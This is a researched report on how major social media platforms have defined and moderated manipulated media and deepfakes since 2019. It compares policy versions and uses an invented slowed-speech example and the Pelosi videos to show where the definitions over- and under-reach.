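# How platform policies define manipulated media and why the definitions keep failing

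## What a manipulated-media rule has to decide

Since 2020, the largest social media companies have had rules on images, video and audio that someone has altered or fabricated. The main companies are Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads), X (formerly Twitter), Google's YouTube, and TikTok. Under these rules, a platform may leave a doctored video alone, label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. All four companies have since rewritten their rules, and the hardest part has been defining which content the rules cover.

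### The terms

Manipulated media are images, video or audio that a platform's rule treats as altered or fabricated, so what counts varies from rule to rule. Synthetic media are images, video or audio generated wholly or partly by software instead of recorded with a camera or microphone. A deepfake is, roughly, realistic AI-generated or AI-altered media that falsely depicts people, places or events.

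None of this requires AI. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), Paris and Donovan coined "cheap fakes" for deceptions that need only cheap software, or none, such as a Photoshop edit, a lookalike, or footage that someone has sped up or slowed down. The term also covered old footage with a new description. That last kind is better treated separately, because the file is genuine and only the words around it are false. In this report, miscaptioned media are unaltered recordings that a poster presents with a false time, place, person or event. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fact-checked misinformation, calls this context manipulation and gives the example of posts that passed off a Singapore resort as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. Fact-checkers have no settled name for it. *COSMOS* (2021), a paper on detecting such posts, lists "out-of-context", "misleading context",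 "re-contextualization" and several more.

The definition of "deepfake" is no more settled. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) reviewed 826 peer-reviewed papers from 2017 to 2025. They used a language model to extract each paper's stated or implied definition, and checked by hand the 120 papers where the model's reasoning and answer disagreed. They found no clear definition in 167 papers. They sorted the other 659 by where the depicted identity comes from, whether the purpose is to deceive, and whether the alteration covers the whole person or scene or only selected features.

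In 71% of the papers, a deepfake is the wholesale transfer of one person's identity onto another in order to deceive, as in the face swaps that gave the word its start on Reddit in 2017. Only 9% include changes to a person's own image, such as a different expression or an older face, and 6% include people who never existed. About 17% allow for deepfakes that deceive nobody, for instance in entertainment or teaching. The figures on deception are rough, since they partly reflect which uses a paper discusses rather than what its definition requires. One 2019 paper applies the word to text comments that pass for human. The agreement on malicious face swaps gives platforms little help, because those are easy to classify under almost any wording. A real politician's speech that someone has altered slightly is harder to classify, and there is little literature on such cases.

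Some definitions disagree about whether AI must be involved. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) requires that the media be plausible enough to create a credible false impression of who did what, when or where, and that AI materially helped to make it. The membership platform Patreon defines deepfakes as "manipulated or digitally-altered" works that portray something unreal, without mentioning AI. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote that wording in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, a study of 40 platforms whose pages they collected in spring 2025. Only nine of the 40 explicitly defined AI-generated content or related terms. These included X, YouTube and TikTok, but not Meta's platforms.

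### Six decisions and one slowed speech

Gao and colleagues draw on two earlier schemes for analysing moderation rules, both of which separate what a rule covers from how the platform finds violations and how it responds to them. For manipulated media, coverage involves four decisions, about technique, degree of alteration, who is misled, and harm. Detection and response bring the total to six. If a company leaves one of these decisions out of the written rule, its staff still make it case by case when they enforce the rule.

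An invented example shows how much each answer matters. A town's mayor, who is sober, gives a speech at the opening of a swimming pool. A week before the local election, somebody slows the town's recording to three quarters of its speed in a free video editor and posts it with the caption "Drunk at noon". Every word is the mayor's own and in the original order. (A real precedent is a slowed video of the US politician Nancy Pelosi, which the reference entry *Cheap fake* dates to August 2020.) If the platform's rule is to label any edited video likely to mislead an ordinary viewer about a candidate during an election, the clip gets a label. The variations that follow change one answer at a time.

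The first decision is which techniques the rule covers. If it covers only media that someone made or altered with AI, it excludes the clip, and the other five answers no longer matter. If the poster had used an AI tool to correct the pitch of the slowed voice, the rule would cover the clip, though viewers would see and hear much the same thing. A rule that depends on how the media was made is a technique-based rule. The writers can also extend the rule beyond edited media to miscaptioned media. The platform could then act on an unedited video of the mayor tripping over a kerb three years ago, posted as this morning's news.

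The degree of alteration matters because nearly everyone who posts a video edits it first, if only by trimming the ends. Gazis and colleagues describe a scale that runs from cropping, compression and colour grading at the bottom, through thinning out a crowd or erasing a banner, to face swaps, cloned voices and fully generated scenes at the top. The slowed speech is hard to place on this scale. It belongs near the bottom if judged by the amount of invented material, since nothing in the picture is new, but near the top if judged by how much it changes what a viewer believes about the mayor. A rule against "significant" edits could therefore be read as allowing or banning the clip until its writers say which of the two they are measuring. Platforms also disagree about how much AI use brings a work under their definitions. Gao and colleagues found that TikTok's definition covers anything AI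 generated or modified, while the art-sharing site Pixiv counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production.

The writers also have to decide which viewers a clip must be likely to mislead, since people who have heard the mayor speak will notice that something is off, while someone scrolling past who doesn't know her may not. They have to decide whom to exempt as well. An exemption for satire protects a comedy account that posts the clip with a laugh track, but not a stranger who downloads the video, cuts the laughter and reposts the same footage, even though the stranger may sincerely believe the mayor was drunk. A local broadcaster that airs the clip to debunk it needs an exemption too. Most research definitions of "deepfake" assume deceptive intent, and a platform's rule could do the same, but its staff see posts and would have to guess at motives.

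The fourth decision concerns harm. A harm-based rule depends on what the media is likely to cause, regardless of how someone made it. The starting rule is partly harm-based, since it applies only to candidates during elections. It would not cover the clip if someone posted it the following spring, although the damage to the mayor's reputation might be just as bad. A rule that required physical danger would not cover the clip on any date, unless the caption also sent an angry crowd to her house.

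A platform can enforce its rule only if someone finds the clip. Software that looks for traces of AI generation won't detect a recording that was merely slowed down. Creator disclosure depends on the uploader to label the clip, and this uploader has a reason not to. A resident might report the post, or a journalist might compare it with the town's original and notice that the speech runs a third longer, but both take time. If these are the only ways to find the clip, the platform will do nothing about it for the first day or two, even though the rule covers it.

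The last decision is how to respond, and a poor response can undo good answers to the other five questions. The platform can remove the clip, demote it (show it to fewer people), label it or leave it alone. If the only available label reads "made with AI", the platform would be adding a false statement to a misleading video. A label that reads "altered" would be accurate, but viewers would have to work out what had been changed. A label saying that someone had slowed the footage would give them that information, but a person would have to establish it first.

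### Catching too much and missing too much

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers content its writers did not mean to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses content they did. A rule can be both. For example, a company that wants to protect voters from deception might label everything made or edited with AI. It would then label the mayor's campaign photo because an aide used an AI tool to erase a litter bin, but not the slowed speech, which was made without AI.

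A rule confined to AI would leave out a large part of what fact-checkers deal with, even allowing for the limits of the available counts. Dufour and colleagues had trained raters classify claims from 135,838 fact-checks, about 80% of which in recent years relied on some image, video or audio. Among the manipulated images, false context was the most common type up to the end of data collection in November 2023, and AI-generated images had been rare until that spring. AI's share is no longer trivial. EDMO (2026), a European network that monitors disinformation, counted 211 items on AI-generated content among 1,253 fact-checking articles in February 2026, or 17%. Some of the remaining 83% will be false text with no picture, so it is not all manipulated media. Both counts also cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine, which may not match what people saw.

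A rule that covers all editing includes the slowed speech, but also every slow-motion wedding video and sports replay. The rule's writers then depend on the conditions about misled viewers and likely harm to exclude the harmless videos. Applying those conditions takes judgement, which is slow and expensive at the scale of a large platform. A technique-based rule is attractive because it requires less judgement. Whether AI made a file is, at least in principle, a question of fact, and software can sometimes answer it. A company can also tolerate more over-inclusion if it labels videos than if it removes them, because a needless label is an irritation but a needless removal takes away someone's speech.

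### The people and systems that apply the rule

Automated systems do much of the initial sorting. Some estimate whether a file's statistical patterns look more like a camera's output or a generator's, and others search for copies of media that a person has already judged. The second kind could find reposts of the mayor's clip only after someone had identified the first post.

Human reviewers apply the written rule to content that software or users have flagged. They must decide whether an ordinary viewer would be fooled, and their own assumptions interfere with that decision. Gao and colleagues cite work by Mink and others in which reviewers' judgements of deepfake LinkedIn profiles varied with the demographic identity the profile displayed.

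Fact-checkers are outside organisations that investigate whether a claim is true. According to LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network rate suspect posts in a programme that Meta launched in 2016. Meta then decides whether to reduce a post's reach, add context or notify people who shared it, but a rating does not lead to removal. Meta announced the end of the programme in the United States in January 2025 and replaced it there with Community Notes.

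Community Notes are short corrections that volunteer users write and rate. X had the system first, and a note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points to two differences from fact-checking that matter for altered video. Meta does not demote a post for having a note, and each note attaches to a single post. Forty copies of the mayor's clip would need forty notes, whereas software can spread one fact-check label to every matching copy. Meta reported about 50,000 published notes from its first year and a half in the United States. In the EU, it attached fact-check labels to more than 49 million pieces of content in 2025. The markets differ, and much of the gap comes from the automatic copying of labels, but false videos also spread through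 copies. Some contributors are AI systems, and eight of them wrote just over half of the visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026.

The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that reviews individual decisions by Meta and no other company. Users can bring a case after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. According to the Board's *How we do our work*, a ruling binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Meta must respond to the Board's policy recommendations but need not adopt them. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, with $130 million at the start and a further $150 million announced in 2022. According to the Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Meta cannot remove members, and the Board takes only a small number of cases.

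The Board also advises Meta on general policy. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* held that notes could improve debate given enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation, but warned against expanding them in repressive states and during some elections and conflicts. When Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, which the notes often rely on. In individual cases the Board also considers Meta's other policies and its human rights commitments, so it can decide a deepfake case on grounds other than the fakery. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, also from September 2026, overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician on the ground that it was hate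 speech against refugees.

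## How the platforms' definitions changed from 2019 to 2026

Facebook and Twitter published their first rules on manipulated media within a month of each other, at the start of 2020, and made most of the six decisions differently. Twitter had begun in autumn 2019, when it announced that it would consult its users, but Facebook published its rules first.

### The first bans

On 6 January 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove videos that met two criteria, according to the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020). First, the video had been edited or synthesised, "beyond adjustments for clarity or quality", in a way that an average person would not notice and that would probably lead viewers to think a person in it "said words that they did not actually say". Second, it was "the product of artificial intelligence or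 machine learning" that merged, replaced or superimposed content onto a video. The policy exempted parody, satire and any video "edited solely to omit or change the order of words".

The ban did not cover cloned voices in audio files or fabricated photographs. It covered invented speech but not invented conduct, so a silent fake video of a politician pocketing an envelope could have stayed up. The slowed-down speech of the sober mayor met neither of the ban's criteria, because the poster had not used AI and the mayor had said every word.

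Two days later Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president for global policy management, explained the ban to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (Bickert, 2020), she described it as "designed to prohibit the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people", and conceded that deepfakes were still relatively rare. Less sophisticated fakes went to Facebook's more than 50 fact-checking partners. If they rated a spliced or miscaptioned video false, Facebook would demote it, cover it with a warning and refuse to run it as an advertisement. This makes the narrow ban easier to defend, because Facebook was keeping its harshest response for fakes that viewers had little chance of spotting. But it also left most manipulated media to a small group of people. Because there were hundreds of millions of posts a week, according to Bickert, Facebook used software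 to choose what the fact-checkers saw first.

Twitter announced its rule on 4 February and began to apply it on 5 March. In a company blog post, two of its managers, Roth and Achuthan, wrote that users may not "deceptively share synthetic or manipulated media that are likely to cause harm". Staff would ask three questions about a post:

- Had someone "significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated" the media?
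- Was the poster sharing it deceptively, judging by the text of the tweet, the file's metadata, the poster's profile and any linked websites?
- Was it likely to affect public safety or cause serious harm, such as mass violence, stalking or voter suppression?

A significant and deceptive alteration was enough for a label or a warning. Removal required likely harm as well.

Twitter's test did not depend on whether AI was used. It covered any edit that fundamentally changed a recording's "composition, sequence, timing, or framing", including both the slowed speech and the kind of word reordering that Facebook exempted. Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020) described the rule as covering a wide range of media but setting narrow conditions for deletion. Axios expected the rule to disappoint Joe Biden and Nancy Pelosi, who had both criticised platforms for letting manipulated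 videos of them spread.

Twitter's consultation drew more than 6,500 responses. Nearly nine in ten of the people surveyed accepted warning labels on significantly altered content. Only 55% of those in the US accepted the removal of all misleading altered media, though support for removal passed 90% where the content was clearly meant to cause certain kinds of harm. The rule Twitter later wrote matches these results, but people chose whether to respond, so the figures are a poor guide to what Twitter's users as a whole thought.

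YouTube and TikTok also had bans by the end of 2020. In October 2020, YouTube said it removed content that had been "technically manipulated or doctored" in a way that misled users and that might pose "a serious risk of egregious harm". The rule covered any manipulation technique, but it expressly excluded clips merely taken out of context and set a very high threshold for harm. TikTok banned deepfakes of people in 2020, according to Tubefilter (2023), a trade publication on online video.

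### False context and realistic scenes, 2023

Twitter, now called X, rewrote its rule in April 2023 to include miscaptioned media. X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) covered "synthetic, manipulated, or out-of-context media" that might deceive people and lead to harm. A genuine video could now break the rule if the poster gave a false source, place or time, misidentified the people in it, misquoted them, or passed off a staged scene as a real event.

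In 2020, X could label an altered video whether or not harm was likely. Its 2023 conditions required some likely harm for labels as well as for removal. X then broadened what counted as harm by adding "widespread confusion on public issues", such as health, the environment, immigration and political stability. A false video about immigration could therefore get a label even if it threatened nobody's safety.

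The drafting was inconsistent. The list of conditions joined alteration and false context with "or", so either was enough. But according to the explanation underneath, X could not label or remove media unless it had "reason to believe" that someone had significantly altered or fabricated it. A strict reading would exclude the genuine footage with false captions that the rewrite had just brought in. X presumably did not intend this, but a moderator working from the text would have had to choose which part to follow.

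X's exemptions were more extensive than in 2020. It allowed satire and cartoons that did not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". It also exempted commentary, posts that corrected a falsehood, and retouched or colour-corrected images.

TikTok's rewrite of March 2023 introduced realism as a trigger. *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) required users to disclose synthetic or "manipulated media that shows realistic scenes" with a sticker or caption, including fake "people, places or events that look like they are real". A user who generated a realistic scene of a pleasant street in a nonexistent town had to label it, even though believing the street was real would harm nobody. None of the 2020 rules described above had covered such content.

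TikTok kept some outright bans alongside the disclosure rule. Users could not post AI likenesses of private individuals or of anyone under 18, even with a label. They could show public figures, but not in fake political or commercial endorsements. A separate rule applied whether or not AI was used. It prohibited material "edited, spliced, or combined" in a way that might mislead someone about real-world events, a description that fits the mayor's clip reasonably well.

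A case study by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition on responsible AI, lists deciding what the disclosure rule should cover among TikTok's challenges (*How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*). When TikTok added an upload switch for AI content in August 2023, Tubefilter found the phrase "realistic scenes" unclear and had to guess at its meaning, although TikTok's guidelines had included a definition for five months. TikTok's *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content*, published that September, announced a labelling tool for creators and the first tests of automatic labels.

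### The turn to labels, 2024

Many countries held elections in 2024, and in February all four companies signed a voluntary pledge to counter deepfakes meant to mislead voters. In a review for EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, Miguel (2024) found that all of them except X had changed their own rules by the middle of the year.

YouTube acted first. From 18 March it required creators to disclose when they had used altered or synthetic media, whether made with generative AI or ordinary editing, to produce realistic content that "a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene, or event". YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* exempted animation, beauty filters, background blur and the use of AI to write scripts or captions. Miguel, borrowing The Verge's description, called the rule an honour system because it relied on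 creators' goodwill. YouTube reserved the right to add a label itself where content might confuse people, but Miguel found no clear criteria for when it would.

YouTube kept its ban on manipulated media alongside the disclosure rule. In March 2026, its *Elections misinformation policies* still prohibited doctored content that posed a serious risk of egregious harm, such as a video altered to make a candidate announce a withdrawal from the race. The phrase "usually beyond clips taken out of context" had softened the earlier exclusion of such clips. YouTube had also banned passing off old footage as current where the risk was equally serious. Its definition of manipulated media is therefore much narrower for removal than for disclosure by creators.

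Meta changed its policy more sharply. After reviewing an altered video of President Biden, the Oversight Board had urged the company to label manipulated media as significantly altered, instead of removing it, when it broke no other rule. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Board also wanted the policy to cover audio, alteration by any technique, and content that shows people doing things they didn't do as well as saying things they didn't say.

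On 5 April 2024, Meta announced that from May it would put a "Made with AI" label on images, video and audio that contained "industry standard AI image indicators" or that the uploader had declared to be AI content. (It later renamed the label "AI info" after a dispute over lightly edited photographs.) High-risk material, for instance on politics, would carry more context. From July, Meta would remove manipulated media only if it broke another of its standards, such as those on voter interference, harassment or incitement.

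Meta's rules therefore covered far more content than the 2020 ban but imposed much milder measures. The Board had asked for a label on content significantly altered by any means, but Meta's standard label depended on signs of AI. Only the label for high-risk material could apply to a clip like the mayor's.

Miguel thought ending removals was possibly a step backward, because Meta's other standards might not cover all the harm that AI fakes can do. That worry is fair, since a convincing fake of a politician admitting to corruption might not count as harassment, incitement or voter interference, and Meta could then only label it. The Board had been concerned about the opposite risk, that Meta would remove harmless speech. Which risk is greater depends partly on how well labels work, and in 2024 the companies were committing to labels with little evidence of that.

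TikTok's new guidelines, which took effect on 17 May, contained longer definitions. TikTok (2024) required a label on AI-generated or edited media showing "realistic-appearing scenes or people", defined as content that "would lead someone to believe that the person shown is real" or that the event took place. Content was "significantly edited" if it showed people doing or saying things they had not, or changed their looks so much that they were hard to recognise. The guidelines also defined misleading media, which covered changes to "composition, sequencing, or timing" that altered the meaning. This wording is close to Twitter's from 2020.

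TikTok prohibited some content even when it was labeled, including "fake authoritative sources or crisis events" and false depictions of public figures in certain contexts, such as making an endorsement. It relaxed its ban on AI likenesses of private adults to cover only cases where the person had not given permission. TikTok would leave up unedited footage presented out of context on a developing public matter, but keep it out of the For You feed, the stream of recommended videos where most people would come across it.

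A week before those guidelines took effect, TikTok also began labelling AI content that users had made with other companies' tools. It relied on Content Credentials, an industry standard under which a file carries a signed record of how it was made and edited. TikTok (2024) warned that the number of automatic labels might rise only gradually at first, because the system would not recognise files without that record.

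### Diverging again, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States, which changed how it dealt with manipulated media there. Its 2020 ban had been narrow because fact-checkers were supposed to handle spliced, slowed and miscaptioned videos. Meta had already dropped that ban before the announcement, so American users were left with AI labels, the high-risk label, Community Notes and the prohibitions in Meta's other standards.

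On the help pages that Gao and colleagues collected in spring 2025, Meta told Instagram users that they had to label AI content "in some cases". The requirement covered realistic video and audio, with penalties for people who repeatedly ignored it. Users did not have to label AI images, although Meta would add a label if its systems detected AI.

In April 2025 X merged its rule into a general policy on spam, scams and fake accounts. X's *Authenticity* (2025) kept most of the 2023 tests but put manipulated and out-of-context media under separate headings. This resolved the earlier contradiction, because the out-of-context heading expressly covered unmanipulated media. In other respects the text became vaguer. X removed the lists of specific harms and public issues, and replaced the exemptions for satire, cartoons, commentary and corrections with permission to share such media "in non-deceptive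 ways".

X also dropped labels from its written rules on deceptive media, while the other companies were moving towards labelling. The 2023 policy had described labels, warnings and links to explanations. The penalties in the Authenticity policy range from reduced reach to deletion and suspension, but don't include labels. X had not abandoned labels everywhere. Gao and colleagues found that it described automatic AI labels elsewhere that spring, and Community Notes can do a similar job.

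X also required nothing of uploaders, according to the same study. It made an exception in March 2026, when it introduced a penalty for posting AI-generated videos of war without disclosing that they were AI-generated. The penalty depends on how a video was made and what it shows, so a miscaptioned recording from an old war falls only under the Authenticity policy, which depends on deception and harm.

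TikTok rewrote its guidelines again in 2025, effective 13 September. Grover (2025) promised clearer and simpler language in *Create, discover, and connect on TikTok with simpler and stronger Community Guidelines*. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, preserved the short version of the guidelines. That version requires a label "when AI or editing is used to realistically depict people or scenes" and prohibits AI content that misleads about "matters of public importance" or harms individuals.

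Social Media Today pointed out that that phrase replaced the named examples of fake sources, crisis events and public figures, and covers more potential misuse. It also tells users less about what TikTok will remove. The summary's ban mentions only AI content, while the full guidelines cover "edited or AI-generated content". Someone who read only the summary could conclude that slowing down the mayor's speech was acceptable.

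Another rewrite of TikTok's rules took effect on 24 September 2026. *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, described clearer wording and structure, and reported that more than 3 billion videos had an AI label. The labelling rule seems to have survived. ConductAtlas recorded the same sentence about realistic depiction on 25 September, and in November *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) still advised marketers to label realistic AI video, images and audio. TikTok has also started to look at accounts as well as posts. In July it announced tests of a system to find accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine, according to *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026).

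YouTube made the biggest change of 2026. In April, its page *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* still required creators to disclose realistic content made with any "audio, video or image creation or editing tools". By 23 October, YouTube had retitled the page *Disclosing use of GenAI content* and narrowed the rule, so that creators must disclose "when they use AI to meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content". The three main cases are the same: making a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, altering footage of a real event or place, and generating a realistic scene that never occurred. YouTube also added music that is the main focus of a video, a case that doesn't depend on whether the picture looks real.

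The person who slowed the mayor's speech to make her seem drunk would have had to disclose the edit in April but not in October. YouTube also dropped an example about doctoring a recording so that a popular singer seems to miss a note, which an ordinary audio editor can do. Its separate ban on doctored content still covers any technique, but only if the content may pose a serious risk of egregious harm, which is unlikely for a missed note or a slurred speech at a swimming pool.

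YouTube had already changed its labels in May. Until then, most labels appeared in the expanded description, where few people would look, and only sensitive subjects such as elections, wars, disasters, finance and health got a prominent label in the video player. YouTube then moved the label for all photorealistic or meaningfully altered AI content to just below the player, or onto the video itself for Shorts (*Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026). An invented surfer in a travel advertisement now gets the same label as an invented missile strike, which makes labeling more consistent but means that a label's prominence no longer helps viewers identify the fakes that matter.

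In May YouTube also began automatically labelling videos when the creator had disclosed nothing and its systems detected "significant photorealistic AI use". This may help explain the narrower rule, since such systems would miss ordinary edits. Creators can usually overrule an automatic label, but in May the exceptions included files whose Content Credentials showed that they were entirely AI-generated. The October wording makes the label permanent on any content with Content Credentials, and doesn't say that the content must be entirely AI-generated. Taken literally, that would include a genuine recording whose credentials note only a small AI edit, though YouTube probably still intends the May condition to apply.

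### The versions side by side

| Version | Technique | Medium | What it must show | Harm required | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, January 2020 | AI only | Video | Words the person never said | None beyond misleading viewers | Removal |
| Meta, from May 2024 | AI for the standard label; any for the high-risk label | Image, video, audio | No limit | None for the standard label; risk of deceiving the public for the high-risk label | Label; from July 2024, removal only under other standards |
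| Twitter, March 2020 | Any | Any media | Significant, deceptive alteration or fabrication | None for a label; serious harm for removal | Label, warning, reduced reach or removal |
| X, April 2023 | Any, or none if the context is false | Image, video, audio | Altered meaning or false context | Widespread confusion, danger to public safety or serious harm | Label, warning, reduced reach or removal |
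| X, April 2025 | Any, or none if the context is false | Any media | Altered meaning or false context | As in 2023, without the detailed lists | Reduced reach, deletion or suspension |
| YouTube ban, by October 2020 | Any technical manipulation | Any content | Anything that misleads users | Serious risk of egregious harm | Removal |
| YouTube disclosure, March 2024 | Any | Video, including its sound | Realistic person, place, scene or event | None | Creator disclosure and label |
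| YouTube disclosure, October 2026 | AI only | Video, including its sound | Photorealistic content, or music as the main focus | None | Creator disclosure and automatic label |
| TikTok, March 2023 | Mainly AI; any for misleading edits | Image, video, audio | Realistic scenes; private people's likeness; misleading edits | None for disclosure | Creator disclosure; removal of banned content |
| TikTok, May 2024 | AI or editing | Image, video, audio | Realistic-appearing scenes or people | None for a label; listed harmful uses for removal | Label or removal |
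| TikTok, September 2025 | AI or editing | Image, video, audio | Realistic people or scenes | None for a label; misleading on public matters, or harm to individuals, for removal | Label or removal |

Labelling has become the usual response to manipulated media, but only Meta replaced removal with it. YouTube and TikTok kept their bans and added disclosure rules, so they now act on more content than before and are no more lenient towards the worst of it. X is the exception because it started with labels in 2020 and later removed them from its main rule.

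The test also changed from deception to realism. The 2020 rules applied to media that would leave viewers with a false belief about what a person had said or what had happened. The disclosure rules apply to media that viewers would mistake for a real recording. An uploader can judge this in a few seconds, without anyone having to find out what the mayor was really like that day. But the rules now cover the surfer, even though viewers need no protection in that case, and miss genuine recordings with false captions.

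The companies have not converged on which editing techniques their rules cover, and Meta and YouTube have moved in roughly opposite directions since 2020. Meta began with a rule that covered only AI and now has a high-risk label that can apply to other kinds of alteration. YouTube's disclosure rule covered any editing tool when it was introduced, but now covers only AI.

### How far the definitions agree

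Miguel (2023) compared the policies of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in a factsheet for EU DisinfoLab, first published in September 2023 and last updated in June 2024. At first, only Facebook and TikTok mentioned AI in their disinformation policies, while X and TikTok used the term "synthetic media". By June 2024, Meta, YouTube and TikTok all referred to AI-generated content or generative AI, and Miguel concluded that the definitions still diverged in places but were "moving towards harmonisation".

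That was true of the vocabulary and the preference for labels, but less true of what the rules covered. In mid-2024, the disclosure rules on YouTube and TikTok extended to ordinary editing, while Meta's standard label did not. YouTube's 2026 change brings it closer to Meta on this point and further from TikTok. Miguel also noticed that the platforms' policies all dealt with images and video, and more recently audio, but overlooked AI-generated text. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that covert influence operations were using its tools to generate text.

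Gao and colleagues' broader but less detailed study of 40 platforms found that 27 explicitly described how they governed AI-generated content. Of these, 25 applied their existing rules to it, for example by adding "including through artificial intelligence" to a ban on impersonation, and 18 had some arrangement for disclosure or labelling. Only five restricted AI content that was otherwise acceptable. Labelling was therefore the main addition to the platforms' existing rules.

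The platforms agree less on what needs a label. OnlyFans and the image library Pixabay require disclosure of all AI-generated content. Six platforms (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, YouTube, TikTok and the video site Vimeo) require it mainly when the result looks realistic. Three of those belong to Meta, so only four companies had independently settled on realism. DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv, where people share art and writing, use labels to separate human work from machine work, whether or not it looks realistic. DeviantArt lets artists ignore a small, insignificant AI component, while Medium wants any AI text or image disclosed, except for help such as grammar checking. On these sites, an obviously fantastical AI-generated dragon would need the same label as a photorealistic portrait, but on YouTube it would need none.

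Gao and colleagues counted what platforms had published, which may differ from what their moderators do. Their entry for YouTube is already out of date. The definition they quoted included "altered or synthetic media" of every kind, but by October 2026 YouTube was asking creators only about AI.

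## Choosing which techniques count: AI only, or any editing

By late 2026, YouTube's disclosure rule and Meta's standard label applied only to AI, while TikTok's labelling rule also covered ordinary editing. There are good practical reasons for an AI-only rule, but some of the best-documented misleading videos since 2019 involved no AI.

### The case for singling out AI

A rule that covers any editing requires moderators to judge whether an edit changed a video's meaning, which can look partisan when the video shows a politician. The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) similarly argues that moderators run less risk of bias against particular viewpoints when they judge how someone made a message rather than whether it is true. But the Board was defending rules about alteration in general, not just alteration with AI.

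People seem to agree a little more easily about AI. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analysed five years of Community Notes on misleading images and videos on X. Volunteer raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36% of the posts with AI-generated videos, compared with about 30% of those with edited or miscaptioned videos. For images, there was almost no difference.

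AI also lets anyone fabricate a realistic scene in seconds, and viewers are bad at spotting the result. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort images into real and AI-generated, 20 at a time. They averaged 54% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Pavão had chosen difficult images, so people would probably do better on a typical sample, but someone making a fake can also generate several versions and post the most convincing one.

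A rule that covers only AI can also be easier to enforce. Many AI tools write metadata into the files they produce, and a platform can read it automatically. When X introduced its penalty for undisclosed AI war videos in March 2026, it planned to find them through this metadata and Community Notes, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. A video slowed down in an ordinary editor usually has no comparable marker.

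AI involvement is much harder to detect without metadata. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated and half genuine but miscaptioned. The most accurate system was right 70% of the time. One specialised detector, RINE, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may be better at detection, but image generators have also improved.

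Professional fact-checkers, too, are often unsure whether AI was used. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 articles by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact about content that AI might have helped to make. Full Fact said unequivocally in only 33 of the articles that AI was involved, and in another 13 it said "almost certainly" or something close to it. It did not try to settle the question in some of the articles, so it could perhaps have been certain more often. But under an AI-only rule someone has to settle it every time, even when the content is plainly fake.

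### The slowed Pelosi video

The argument for covering every technique is that a slowed recording deceives viewers just as much as a cloned voice does. The standard example is a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. At a think-tank event on 22 May 2019, she said that President Trump's refusal to cooperate with congressional investigations amounted to a "coverup". Someone slowed the recording to about 75% of its original speed, which made her sound drunk. They also seem to have raised the pitch, since slowing a voice deepens it.

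Harwell (2019) reported in *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* that one copy of the video on Facebook had 2.3 million views and more than 46,000 shares by Friday morning, two days after the speech. By the following Monday it had 2.8 million views, according to PolitiFact. Hany Farid, a digital-forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Harwell it was striking that "such a simple manipulation can be so effective".

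YouTube removed the Pelosi video for breaking its policies. Facebook chose to show it to fewer people, The Washington Times (2019) reported. When Facebook published its AI-only ban the following January, it told Reuters that the video "does not meet the standards of this policy and would not be removed" (Raina, 2020). Like the mayor's slowed speech, the video involved no AI and no invented words. Facebook clearly left it out of the ban deliberately, since by then it was probably the most famous doctored political video in the United States.

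Facebook explained that if it removed every video fact-checkers had rated false, people would still find those videos elsewhere, whereas labels would give viewers context. Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* quotes this reasoning along with a reply from Pelosi's spokesman, Drew Hammill, who said the real problem was Facebook's refusal to stop disinformation, not video-editing technology. Facebook's reasoning is a reasonable defence of labels, but it doesn't justify treating AI differently, because a deepfake that Facebook removes is also still available elsewhere.

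A second slowed video of Pelosi, posted in August 2020, tested the new rule. The user who posted it on a Thursday evening added, "I bet this gets taken down!" Facebook left it up, though a fact-checker rated it "partly false" that Sunday. By Monday, users had shared it more than 91,000 times, according to The Day's *Another fake Pelosi video goes viral on Facebook*.

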